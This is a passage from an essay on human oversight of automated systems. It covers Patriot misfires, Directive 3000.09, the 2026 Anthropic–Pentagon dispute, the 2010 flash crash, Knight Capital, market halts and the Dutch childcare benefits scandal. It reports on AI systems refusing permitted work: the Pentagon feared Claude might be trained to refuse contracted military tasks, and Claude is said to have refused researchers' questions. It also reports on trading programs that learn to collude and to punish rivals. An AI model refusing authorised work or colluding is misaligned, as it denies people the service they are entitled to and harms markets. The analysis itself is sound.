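Colin Holbrook and colleagues (2024) raised the apparent stakes by asking people to decide whether to kill targets in simulated drone strikes. A robot then agreed or disagreed with each decision at random. Participants reversed most of the decisions it disagreed with, and their accuracy fell sharply. The participants were again civilians. Paul Lushenko, a US Army officer, has surveyed American officers about their trust in AI, but their answers may not predict how they would act during an alarm with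 one minute left to decide. An experiment much closer to the Patriot case would put trained crews on a realistic simulator, with some false targets among the real ones.

### When a supervisor adds errors

People sometimes reject good advice from machines as well as accept bad advice. In July 1988, the American warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship's Aegis combat system correctly recorded that the aircraft was climbing, but members of the crew reported that it was descending towards them.

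In an example with invented figures, a system makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 20 are wrong. Its supervisor catches 30 per cent of the wrong ones and overrides 5 per cent of the correct ones.

| | No supervisor | With a supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations followed | 20 | 14 |
| Correct recommendations overridden | 0 | 49 |
| Total errors | 20 | 63 |
| Total loss if following a wrong recommendation costs 100 and overriding a correct one costs 1 | 2,000 | 1,449 |
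| Total loss if they cost 5 and 1 | 100 | 119 |

The supervisor triples the number of errors, because she catches six wrong recommendations but overrides 49 correct ones. She can still be worth having, but only if following a wrong recommendation causes at least 8.2 times as much loss as overriding a correct one (49 divided by 6). In general, supervision is worthwhile when p × d × L is greater than (1 − p) × w × M. As before, p is the chance that a recommendation is wrong, d is the share of wrong ones that the supervisor catches, and L is the loss from following one. The share of correct recommendations that she overrides is w, and M is the loss each time she does.

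If the system recommends bombing a house, following a wrong recommendation may kill a family, while refusing a correct one may only mean that the target is still there tomorrow. The ratio of these harms is easily above 8.2. But if a Patriot operator refuses to fire at a real missile, the missile may hit a base with hundreds of people inside. For missile defence, the ratio could be close to or even below one, in which case this supervisor would do more harm than good.

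A supervisor is harder to justify when the system is more accurate. If the system is wrong only twice in 1,000 recommendations and she performs as before, she prevents 0.6 errors and adds about 50, so the ratio has to exceed 83 for her to be worth having. Making her less likely to override correct recommendations would help. If she overrode only 0.5 per cent of them in the original example, total errors would fall to about 19, slightly fewer than with no supervisor. One way to do this is to let her ask for a second sensor reading when she is unsure, so that she doesn't have to accept or reject the recommendation immediately.

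### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon's main rule on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, dates from 2012, nine years after the Patriot shootdowns, and was revised in January 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. It requires designers to let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

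The directive is most specific about what happens before a weapon reaches the battlefield. Developers must test the weapon in realistic conditions, against enemies who adapt and try to defeat it. The weapon should complete its attacks within the time and area the commander intended, or else stop or ask for further instructions. Operators need adequate training and controls they can easily understand. Senior officials, including the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before anyone uses it, unless it is exempt.

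The directive does not require a person to approve each shot. American diplomats explained in 2018 that "appropriate" was deliberately flexible, and that human judgement could mean deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon. It also does not ban autonomous weapons, although Nye's 2021 review of *The Age of AI* gave the impression that American policy did. The directive does not apply to cyber weapons, and it barely covers software that only recommends targets, where automation bias may be the main danger. The deputy defence secretary can waive the senior review for urgent military need.

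One exemption from the senior review covers human-supervised weapons that defend a crewed base or ship against sudden or massed attacks. A Patriot battery guarding an airfield would probably qualify. The supervisor calculation supports this exemption because hesitation can do so much harm during such attacks. But the shootdowns happened in this kind of defence, so thorough testing is crucial. Developers who tested a battery only against missiles would never have learned that it misidentified a landing Tornado as one.

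The directive is the department's own policy, so a defence secretary can rewrite it without a vote in Congress. Since 2023, the law has required the Pentagon to notify Congress of changes to the directive. The two Senate bills on military AI, still pending in November 2026, could make some limits harder to remove.

In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a strategy memorandum ordering officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every Pentagon contract for AI services. The clause would prevent suppliers from setting their own limits on how officers use a model, so only the law and the department's internal rules, such as Directive 3000.09, would restrict its use. Anthropic was already refusing to agree to these terms.

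### How the dispute with Anthropic began

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. In July 2025, the Pentagon gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms for military users allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California treated these facts as undisputed in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

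That autumn, the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of its restrictions but kept these two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in emails that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given how grave a mistake could be. Anthropic also believed that AI made possible forms of surveillance that existing law had not been written to address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its users intended.

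Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that no supplier would have a veto over the department. He gave the company until five o'clock on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that the company is a danger to national security and the second implies that it is essential.

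Anthropic refused. On the afternoon of the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, and he issued his formal determination on 3 March. The next morning, Emil Michael, the official who had written the memo justifying the determination, emailed Amodei about a draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

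### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in both California and Washington because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. In the California case, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its criticism. She accepted that the Pentagon could choose its own suppliers, but not that it could ban its contractors from doing unrelated business with a company it disliked.

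The evidence did not support the warning in Michael's memo that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic cannot access, change or shut down a model once it is running on the Pentagon's systems, and cannot see what officers ask it. Each new version has to pass the department's own evaluations. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so only its distrust of the company set Claude apart.

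The appeals court in Washington took a different view at a hearing in May. Judge Gregory Katsas worried that the model was "still unpredictable", and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. But Judge Karen Henderson saw no evidence of malice and called the designation "a spectacular overreach by the department", as quoted in Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

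On 25 September, the court ruled for the Pentagon by two votes to one. Katsas wrote that the department had reasonably feared Anthropic might design Claude to refuse military tasks that the department considered necessary and permitted by contract. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority as having "no reason to doubt" the company's noble intentions. The majority focused on what Anthropic did, regardless of its motives. According to the law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), Henderson read the law as requiring a malicious motive.

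The rulings conflict less than they seem to. Anthropic cannot change a model that the Pentagon is already using, but it decides how to train the next one. The department's tests might reveal a new refusal before officers depended on the model, though no test covers every request they could make. The majority's evidence was still weak. Steptoe mentions a federal agency where Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions, and a claim that Anthropic had objected to a planned operation. According to the California ruling, which appears to describe the same two episodes, the agency had been using the ordinary commercial version and Anthropic helped fix the problem, and Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company did not object to the operation.

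Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that by mid-September the Pentagon was preparing to move all its classified AI work to other suppliers by October. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek (2026) in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Two days later, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree to rehear the case because it had reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018.

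### Elected governments or expert suppliers

The Pentagon's claim rests on democratic accountability, since voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company. If every supplier could add its own conditions, officers would have to remember which missions each program's maker approved of. Michael also said in a court declaration that Anthropic had suggested the Pentagon call it in real time to request an exception to one of its limits. If that is accurate, a company executive would have had to decide on the request during an emergency, perhaps within minutes and without the intelligence the officers had.

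Amodei wrote in January that Anthropic's proposals came from its understanding of how its models behave and fail, and that it was "not second-guessing" the Pentagon's expertise in running operations. Engineers who have watched a model fail thousands of times know things about it that a general does not. Aircraft makers similarly set limits on speed and weight, and nobody accuses them of interfering with military command.

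This argument fits autonomous weapons better than surveillance. Whether Claude can reliably tell a soldier from a farmer is largely a technical question, and the answer may change as models improve. But AI engineers have no special authority over how much the government should know about its citizens, which is a political question. Anthropic may be right that the law is out of date, but only Congress can update it. The company was still entitled to refuse to sell a product for either purpose, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch suppliers.

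Contract limits are also a weak form of oversight. Anthropic could not technically enforce its military terms or directly see how the Pentagon used Claude. If the Pentagon had accepted both limits, compliance would have depended on its own officers. OpenAI says its contracts with the department rule out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and "high-stakes automated decisions", as quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). These limits sound much like the ones Hegseth would not accept from Anthropic. Either he objected more to the company than to the limits, or the two sets of terms differ in ways the published wording does not show.

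Under the best division of labour, suppliers would have to disclose what they know about failures, independent testers would check those disclosures, and officials who answer to voters would make the decision. This works only if suppliers can report failures without being punished for it. Seventeen former national security officials told the appeals court in October that the ruling would discourage AI companies from building in safeguards, as MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reported. A company that has watched Anthropic lose its military business may also decide not to disclose that its own model is unreliable, which would leave the Pentagon with authority over a system it understood less well.

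### Oversight against a faster enemy

All of this takes time, which an enemy may not allow. If 100 drones attacked a base within a minute, an operator who spent ten seconds approving each shot would need almost 17 minutes to approve one shot per drone. A force that requires individual approval would lose to one that doesn't, which is partly why Schmidt now expects people to be "on the loop" for conventional weapons.

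The objection is convincing for this kind of defence but much less so for less urgent decisions. An officer choosing which bridge to bomb next week has time for an hour's review. Acting quickly can also do harm when the target is wrong, as in 2003, when Patriot crews mistook coalition aircraft for enemy targets and shot them down.

People can keep some control without slowing the weapon down if they make their decisions earlier. In 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, proposed that governments limit the types of target autonomous weapons may attack, and where, for how long and on what scale they may operate. It also proposed banning autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently predict. For example, after air controllers have sent all friendly aircraft out of one sector of the sky, an officer could let a battery fire into it automatically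 for 20 minutes.

Limits on place and time are more dependable than limits on targets, because a weapon can follow them using only a clock and its position. To follow a limit on targets, it must first identify them correctly. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado was following a target limit, a self-defence rule meant for anti-radiation missiles. The limit failed because the computer misclassified the aircraft as one of these missiles. Narrower criteria could have prevented that without slowing the crew down. But a preset limit can also go out of date during a battle. A damaged aircraft may have to cross the closed sector to reach its runway, and someone must then be able to switch the battery off.

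That person needs to know the system well. Wood proposes treating operators like soldiers who handle dogs. A handler cannot inspect a dog's reasoning, but after long training together he knows what it does well and what distracts it. He also remains responsible for what it does. Wood warns against treating trust as a single quality. A targeting system might find enemy vehicles reliably but fail to account for civilians nearby. A handler who knew this might use it in open desert but not in a town.

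*Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, by Wood and Andrew Rebera, adds that judgement is a limited resource. An operator who has to judge every alarm on a long shift will have little judgement left for the one that matters. Wood and Rebera also doubt that any system can learn every reason for holding fire, because an experienced soldier notices things that nobody thought to put in the training data.

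The Patriot crews had formal training, but they had learned to recognise generic threats, not false alarms. For this proposal to work, handlers would need regular practice with a system that was sometimes wrong, and prompt feedback on whether they had been right to trust it. Real combat would not give them enough practice or feedback.

Dogs also change slowly, whereas a handler who has spent a year learning one AI model's behavior could find much of that knowledge out of date overnight. Anthropic cannot update a deployed Claude model the way other companies update software, so it trains a new model to replace the old one, and the replacement may fail in different ways. An armed force that wanted handlers would have to retrain them for every new version and keep using an older model while they learned, even if its enemy had already switched to a newer one.

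## Automated trading and the market crash of May 2010

By 2010, computer programs were trading shares much faster than anyone could follow, so a person could no longer approve each trade. Schmidt expected armies to reach this point much later. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the programs drove American share prices down and back up within about half an hour, although none is known to have malfunctioned.

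### Half an hour on 6 May

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates shares, took nearly five months to publish an explanation. Their *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) starts with E-mini futures, contracts whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. Markets were already nervous about Greek government debt. By 2:30 p.m. in New York, offers to buy E-minis had shrunk from nearly $6 billion that morning to $2.65 billion.

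A mutual fund company then began selling 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. Reuters later identified the company as Waddell & Reed, according to Fortune (2015). The first buyers included high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second and avoid holding much for long.

| Time | E-mini futures |
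|---|---|
| 2:32 p.m. | The fund's program starts selling |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | High-frequency traders, who have built up about 3,300 contracts, sell 2,000 of them; the price falls about 3% |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | They trade 27,000 contracts, largely with each other, but add only about 200 to their holdings; the price falls another 1.7% |
| 2:45:28 | The exchange's computers stop trading for five seconds |
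| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the price steadies and then rises |
| About 2:51 | The fund's program finishes selling |
| 3:08 | The price is almost back to where it was before the fall |

The fall spread to shares through traders who bought the cheap futures and sold the matching shares. At about 2:45, many firms' share-trading programs stopped automatically because prices had moved beyond preset limits. Staff then had to decide whether to restart them. They wondered whether the data were wrong, whether the exchanges would later cancel trades, and whether there had been a catastrophe they hadn't heard about. Many firms stayed out of the market. Some traded by hand, but they could follow only a few shares because volume had risen nearly tenfold.

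Some shares sold for a penny because so few buyers were left, and others sold for $100,000. Dealers had posted these prices as placeholders to meet a rule that they must always quote a price, and did not expect anyone to accept them. That evening the exchanges agreed to cancel more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60 per cent above or below the 2:40 price.

Each firm that paused its trading program was overseeing it sensibly, but together the pauses left the market short of buyers. Human intervention can therefore make a failure worse if many overseers react to the same alarm in the same way.

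### How an ordinary rule fed the fall

The fund's program aimed to sell 9 per cent of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time. High-frequency traders were passing the same contracts back and forth, which raised the volume without bringing in new buyers, and the program responded by selling faster. The rule looked cautious because heavy trading usually means there are plenty of buyers.

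A simplified model shows how sensitive such a rule is. Let B be the number of contracts other people trade each minute, s the number the program sells, and k the number of times each contract it sells changes hands within the minute. Total volume is B + ks, so the program next sells 0.09 × (B + ks) contracts. If k is below about 11, sales settle at 0.09B / (1 − 0.09k).

Suppose B is 10,000. If each contract changes hands once, the program's sales settle at about 990 contracts a minute. If each changes hands five times, they settle at about 1,640, and if ten times, at 9,000. If each changes hands 12 times, sales keep growing by about 8 per cent a minute. The fund could not have learned k, the number of times each contract changes hands, by reading its own program, because k depended on other firms' secret programs.

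Nobody could have approved these trades one by one. High-frequency traders exchanged 27,000 contracts in 14 seconds, and a person spending ten seconds on each would have needed 75 hours. But people had time to consider which program to use. For an earlier sale of similar size, the same fund had combined manual trading with programs that took account of price and time, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours. Barclays supplied the program used on 6 May but left the settings to the fund, according to New York Times coverage quoted in Can Turtles Fly's *Flash Crash report released* (2010). Setting a price limit in that program would have given people more useful control than having a supervisor watch the trades.

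### Who caused the crash

In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010) used records of every E-mini trade over four days to study high-frequency traders. They conclude that these firms made the crash worse but did not cause it. When a price is about to fall, their programs tend to take the last offers to buy at that price, ahead of slower traders. On a calm day this makes the price change a few thousandths of a second sooner, but on 6 May it used up offers to buy when there were hardly any left.

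The size of the fund's sale alone cannot explain the fall. The program sold about 35,000 contracts while the price was falling and the other 40,000 in roughly six minutes after the pause, when the price was rising.

In *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets*, Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen attribute the crash to a breakdown in the trading that normally keeps prices aligned between markets. They argue that this left a large seller with only the buyers in its own market. INSEAD Knowledge reports that the shares whose prices first diverged between exchanges were also the first to crash. Menkveld and Yueshen call this evidence suggestive. It is not conclusive, because the same shortage of buyers could have caused both the divergence and the crash.

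In 2015, American authorities accused Navinder Sarao, a British trader, of contributing to the crash. According to the CFTC's complaint (2015), he had used a program that usually placed four to six very large sell orders at once. He did not intend to complete these orders, which made other traders think that many people wanted to sell, a form of manipulation called spoofing. On 6 May 2010 his orders came to about $200 million, between 20 and 29 per cent of all sell orders at the time, and he changed or replaced them 19,000 times, according to Treasury & Risk (2015). James Moser, who oversaw the CFTC's work on the 2010 report, said investigators had records of every order but did not look for spoofing. Sarao later admitted contributing to an extreme imbalance between buy and sell orders that day, and a court ordered him to pay more than $38 million, according to the CFTC's *Federal Court in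 Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016).

None of these explanations accounts for the crash by itself. The CFTC listed 12 days on which Sarao's orders had affected prices, but only one became known for a crash. Two single-day sales at least as large as the fund's had taken place in the previous year, and high-frequency traders were active every day. Bart Chilton, a CFTC commissioner, was probably right to say in *Crash Cart* (2010) that there was "no one culprit". The crash came from a combination of factors, so testing each program alone would not have revealed the risk.

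### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, a firm that handled about a tenth of American share trading, had a much simpler failure on 1 August 2012. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a technician missed one server when the firm was installing new code on eight servers that sent orders to exchanges. That server still held a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new software reused the signal that switched the old function on.

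The old function had counted completed trades to determine when to stop. In 2005 Knight moved the counter elsewhere in its system and did not retest the function. When the market opened one morning in 2012, the server kept sending orders for shares that Knight had already bought or sold. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders became more than 4 million trades, and Knight lost over $460 million. The loss pushed Knight to the edge of bankruptcy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013).

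Knight's staff had much more time than the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado, and they could have disconnected the system. The firm's computers had also sent employees 97 emails mentioning an error with the old function, starting at 8:01 a.m., an hour and a half before trading opened. Nobody acted on the emails because Knight had not designed them as alerts and staff generally did not read them.

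Soon after the market opened, senior employees saw a huge position building up in an internal account. The account mixed trades from several sources, so they couldn't tell where the position came from. Their monitoring screen did not show the account's limit, and it lagged when trading was heavy. Engineers tried to find the fault while the system was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated the old function on those as well.

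Knight had given its staff no clear rule about when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. They tried to understand the problem while the system was still running, although disconnecting it first would have given them all the time they needed.

An automatic limit would have stopped the trading much sooner. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected it to anything that could block orders. The firm ended up with positions worth about $6.65 billion, including both shares it had bought and shares it had sold without owning. If these positions grew at a steady rate, they passed $2 million in about one second, and even a $100 million limit would have stopped the system in about 40 seconds.

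Knight had also missed an earlier warning. In October 2011 it lost nearly $7.5 million when it mistakenly used data from a disaster exercise in live trading, much as NORAD's test scenario had entered its live system in 1979. Knight fixed that problem without checking whether its other systems could send mistaken orders.

### Limits and halts

Since 2011, an SEC rule has required brokers with direct access to exchanges to block orders that are clearly mistaken or would exceed preset financial limits. Brokers must review these controls at least once a year, and the chief executive must certify them. According to the SEC (2013), Knight was the first firm punished under the rule, and it paid $12 million to settle. Its compliance department had checked that existing controls worked, but not whether any were missing, and concluded that the firm met the requirements. Its chief executive signed a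 certificate saying only that the firm had "processes" for complying. A legal duty to oversee a system can produce this kind of paperwork unless someone asks what would happen if the system failed.

Limits on individual firms cannot stop a crash caused by many firms, so exchanges also halt trading. They adopted market-wide halts in 1988, after the crash of October 1987. These did not take effect in 2010 because they required a 10 per cent fall in the Dow Jones index, which fell about 9 per cent. Regulators soon proposed halting trading in any share whose price moved 10 per cent within five minutes, as WatersTechnology's *NYSE Helps Chop Off Fat-Finger Mistakes* reported. They later replaced this rule with moving price limits.

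| Control | When it operates | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-trade limit | An order looks mistaken or would exceed a financial limit | The broker's system blocks it |
| Futures pause | The price moves too far too quickly | Trading stops briefly, for five seconds in the 2010 case |
| Single-share halt | A large company's share is stuck for 15 seconds at a limit about 5% from its recent average | Trading in that share stops for at least five minutes |
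| Market-wide halt | The S&P 500 falls 7% or 13% in a day, before 3:25 p.m. | All American share trading stops for 15 minutes |
| Market closure | The S&P 500 falls 20% in a day | Trading stops until the next day |

A five-second pause is too short for people to work out what is happening. CME Group (2010), which runs the futures exchange, said the pause let traders add, change or cancel orders. The pause also interrupted the feedback between programs, because nobody could pass contracts back and forth and the fund's program had no new trading volume to follow. CME Group later pointed out that shares, which had no such pause, kept falling after futures had stopped. That is good evidence that the pause helped, although CME was defending its own system and futures prices might have been about to rise anyway.

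A 15-minute halt gives people time to check their data and decide what they are willing to pay. Trading restarts with an auction, in which the exchange collects orders and matches them at a single price. Traders who are a few thousandths of a second faster then have much less of an advantage. For this reason, Kirilenko and colleagues recommend short pauses followed by such auctions.

### Do halts calm trading?

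The most thorough test of market-wide halts came in March 2020, when fear of Covid-19 set off four of them in ten days. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), written by a group of exchanges and trading firms, found that prices became less volatile soon after trading resumed, and concluded that the halts had probably calmed the market without causing harm. But the index still ended three of the four days lower than it had been at the halt, and it fell 12 per cent on 16 March.

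People were closely involved in running these halts. Before each one began, the New York Stock Exchange opened a conference call with other exchanges and the regulators, and kept it open until all trading had resumed. CME staff stopped futures trading by hand about a minute after each trigger. The fourth reopening was the quickest, partly because everyone had practised on the first three.

The strongest criticism of halts is that they can bring forward the selling they are meant to slow. Suppose a trader would lose 1 per cent by selling now, but by waiting expects to lose 4 per cent if a halt leaves her unable to sell and nothing otherwise. She should sell if she thinks the chance of a halt is above 25 per cent. Her sale pushes the price closer to the threshold, which gives the next trader a reason to sell too. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, a 2024 paper by Hui Chen and colleagues,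 reports a similar result from a mathematical model in which prices became more volatile near the threshold and more likely to reach it.

China's experience supports the criticism. In January 2016 the country introduced a rule that halted trading for 15 minutes after a 5 per cent fall and closed the market for the day after a 7 per cent fall. On 7 January the market reached the first threshold within 15 minutes of opening. When trading resumed, sellers had only two percentage points left before they would be locked in, compared with six under the equivalent US rule. The market reached the second threshold almost at once, and the authorities suspended the rule that evening.

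The American halts of 2020 provide little evidence about this effect, because three came within six minutes of the opening, one of them after one second. The index fell gradually towards the threshold only on 18 March, over about two hours. Just before that halt, the number of shares on offer at the best prices was similar to its level in calm January trading for most types of share, so traders do not seem to have left the market in advance. This evidence comes from only one afternoon, but it suggests that the effect depends on how the thresholds are set.

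Halting trading in individual shares can also cause problems. On 24 August 2015, American exchanges made nearly 1,300 such halts. Many of these halts affected funds that hold a basket of shares, and traders struggled to price a fund when some of its shares were not trading.

### Trading programs that learn

The fund's program in 2010 followed one fixed rule. Newer programs can learn their own rules, and large language models can read the news and recommend trades. In April 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that firms using similar models or data might take similar positions and then all sell in a crisis. If 20 firms used the same model and each sold $205 million of futures on its recommendation, together they would sell as much as the fund did in 2010, even though no firm had placed an unusually large order or broken its own limit.

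In 2025, Anne Lundgaard Hansen and Seung Jung Lee, economists in the Federal Reserve system, had language models repeat classic experiments on herding. The models followed the crowd less than people did and relied more on their own information. But the researchers could lead them to herd by telling them to maximise profit, which is what a trading firm would normally want. In a simulated stock market, also in 2025, Alejandro Lopez-Lira found that language models stuck to the trading strategy in their instructions even when it lost money. As in the simulated nuclear crises, the wording of the instructions matters a great deal, so a regulator would need to know how a firm uses a model as well as which model it has bought.

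Learning programs might also cooperate against other traders without anyone telling them to. Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji simulated this in work published in 2025. Their programs learned by trial and error and could not communicate, yet they came to trade less aggressively and made higher profits than they would have by competing. In some simulations, they learned to punish a program that started trading more aggressively. In others, each program had learned from a few bad results to avoid aggressive trading, even where it would have been profitable.

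Trading halts and order limits would not catch collusion between trading programs, because prices would not move suddenly and no order would look wrong. The collusion would also be difficult to prosecute under laws that require an agreement between people. Auditors could test the programs together in a simulated market, but they would need access to models that competing firms keep secret. The Bank of England raised the more alarming possibility that a program might learn that crises are profitable and act to cause one. There is no public evidence that a program has done this in a real market.

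The older controls are still in use. On 9 April 2025, an announcement that the United States would suspend new tariffs set off repeated automatic pauses in the trading of share-index futures, according to Interactive Brokers. These pauses limit how fast prices move whether a person, a fixed rule or a learned model placed the orders, so regulators did not need to understand the programs involved.

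### Could rival states halt a crisis?

Military systems could also escalate by reacting to each other. If two automated defences each answered an attack with 20 per cent more force than it received, the tenth response would be about six times as strong as the first attack. Pausing both systems would help for the same reason a pause helped in 2010, and it would give leaders time to make decisions, as Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher want.

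A similar pause would be hard to arrange between nuclear-armed states because no one has the power to impose it on them. American regulators and exchanges have legal authority to stop trading, as Sidley's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers* (2020) sets out, and their computers enforce the halt on everyone at once, so a trader gains little from it. The United Nations Security Council can demand a ceasefire, but five of the nuclear-armed states can veto the demand. A country that paused on its own could not be sure that its rival had done the same, and might be giving the rival time to move forces into position.

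Exchanges can also undo some of the damage in a market, whereas no one can reverse the sinking of a ship. By the evening of 6 May, the exchanges had cancelled the worst of the day's trades. But this remedy is limited even in finance. In Knight's case, exchanges cancelled only a few of the trades, and the firm bore the loss on the rest.

A stock market normally opens again the next day, and the companies whose shares fell still have their factories and customers. Exchanges can therefore set a threshold for halting trading, see how it works and change it after a bad experience, as China did within four days. States cannot learn about nuclear escalation through this kind of trial and error.

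Rivals could still agree in advance to pause in a narrow situation, such as drones and ships operating near each other, where each side can see whether the other has stopped. They would have to choose the threshold for triggering a pause carefully. If it were public, a commander who expected a pause might attack just before it, as traders hurry to sell before a halt. An enemy could also provoke a pause when it needed one.

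The controls on individual firms are easier to copy, because a state can adopt them without its rival's agreement. An armed force could cap the number of targets its system may attack in an hour and have the system stop automatically at that limit. It could also train operators to disconnect a system that behaves strangely before they try to diagnose the problem. The cap would have to be higher for a battery defending a base, where people could die if it stopped, than for a system choosing targets in enemy territory.

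## The Dutch childcare benefits scandal and Europe's oversight law

Officials in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal harmed families one at a time, so it took years to come to light, whereas the market crash of 2010 was obvious within minutes. The tax authority falsely accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud, according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), and some lost their jobs or homes when it made them repay their benefits. A computer model selected many of the applications for officials to check. An official decided each of these cases, but for years nobody with the power to stop the model properly examined whom it was selecting.

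### How the model chose applications

The Dutch state reimburses part of the cost of childcare, up to 96 per cent for parents on low incomes. It pays in advance and calculates the exact entitlement later, so parents can end up owing money. In 2013 the benefits service, then part of the tax authority, built a model to find mistakes in applications for childcare and rent benefits before it paid out.

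The finance ministry described the model in a letter to parliament, *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021). Staff trained it on thousands of past applications that officials had judged correct or incorrect, and it calculated which characteristics were associated with errors. If mistakes were more common when the nursery was over 10 kilometres from the family's home, for example, a longer distance raised the score. The model used dozens of such indicators, including income, number of children and whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Their weights changed as staff added newly reviewed applications.

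Every month from April 2013 to November 2019, the model scored new and changed applications from 0 to 1 for the risk that they contained an error. Over 90 per cent scored below 0.2. Officials reviewed the highest-scoring applications, and the number they reviewed depended on how many staff were available. New applicants sometimes waited months for their first payment during the review. People who already received a benefit kept the old amount but had to wait for any increase.

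The reviewing officials checked whether each application met the legal conditions, but they did not see its score or the reason for it. The tax authority admitted that the official "does not know why the system selects a case" (quoted in *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, a July 2020 report by the Dutch privacy regulator, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens).

This model was far simpler than a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time). Its training produced a scorecard that gave each indicator a number of points, and the regulator obtained eight of these scorecards. Amnesty International calls the model a black box, which is how it looked to the reviewing officials. Specialists could read the scorecards, but the service did not show the officials the reasons for a score.

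### What counted as an error

Officials reduced or stopped the benefit in 60 to 70 per cent of the applications that the model selected, according to the benefits service's own study, *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (Dienst Toeslagen, 2024). This high rate may not show that the model selected well, because until late 2019 the service applied the law so strictly that a family could lose the whole benefit over a small mistake.

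Suppose a year of childcare costs €10,000. The state pays 90 per cent, or €9,000, and the mother should pay the other €1,000 but pays only €900. The state has then paid €90 too much, because 90 per cent of the €9,900 actually paid is €8,910. Officials could still reclaim the full €9,000. The Council of State, the highest court for such disputes, accepted this all-or-nothing reading of the law until October 2019.

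Parents could also lose the benefit by not answering a letter. The study included a sample of 100 cases in which the model selected a childcare application and officials then stopped the benefit. Officials had asked 92 of these applicants for information, and 88 had not replied fully. Only six of the 88 got a reminder, although the law required one before officials stopped a payment.

The service trained the model further on the results of these reviews, so the model learned to find people who were likely to break a strict rule or leave a letter unanswered. Most such people are not committing fraud. A parliamentary inquiry concluded in 2024 that the service had confused the risk of error with the risk of fraud.

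### How much of the harm came from the model

Political pressure made the strict rules worse. Politicians had demanded tougher action against fraud since 2011, and their demands grew after a criminal group brought people from Bulgaria to the Netherlands just long enough to claim benefits in their names. Amnesty International reports that the tax authority had to recover enough money from suspected fraudsters to pay for its new detection methods. This gave it a reason to reclaim money from suspects whether or not they had committed fraud.

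Officials also discriminated without using the model. After a fraud warning about 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality, they investigated all 6,047 applicants with that nationality.

A simple debt threshold did further damage. If officials had labelled a parent a fraudster and the parent owed more than €3,000, the service automatically recorded deliberate intent or gross negligence and refused to let the parent repay in instalments. About 12 per cent of the childcare applications the model selected led to this record, compared with 0.9 per cent of the rent applications. The model scored both kinds of application the same way, so the difference probably comes mainly from the childcare rules and the larger sums parents owed.

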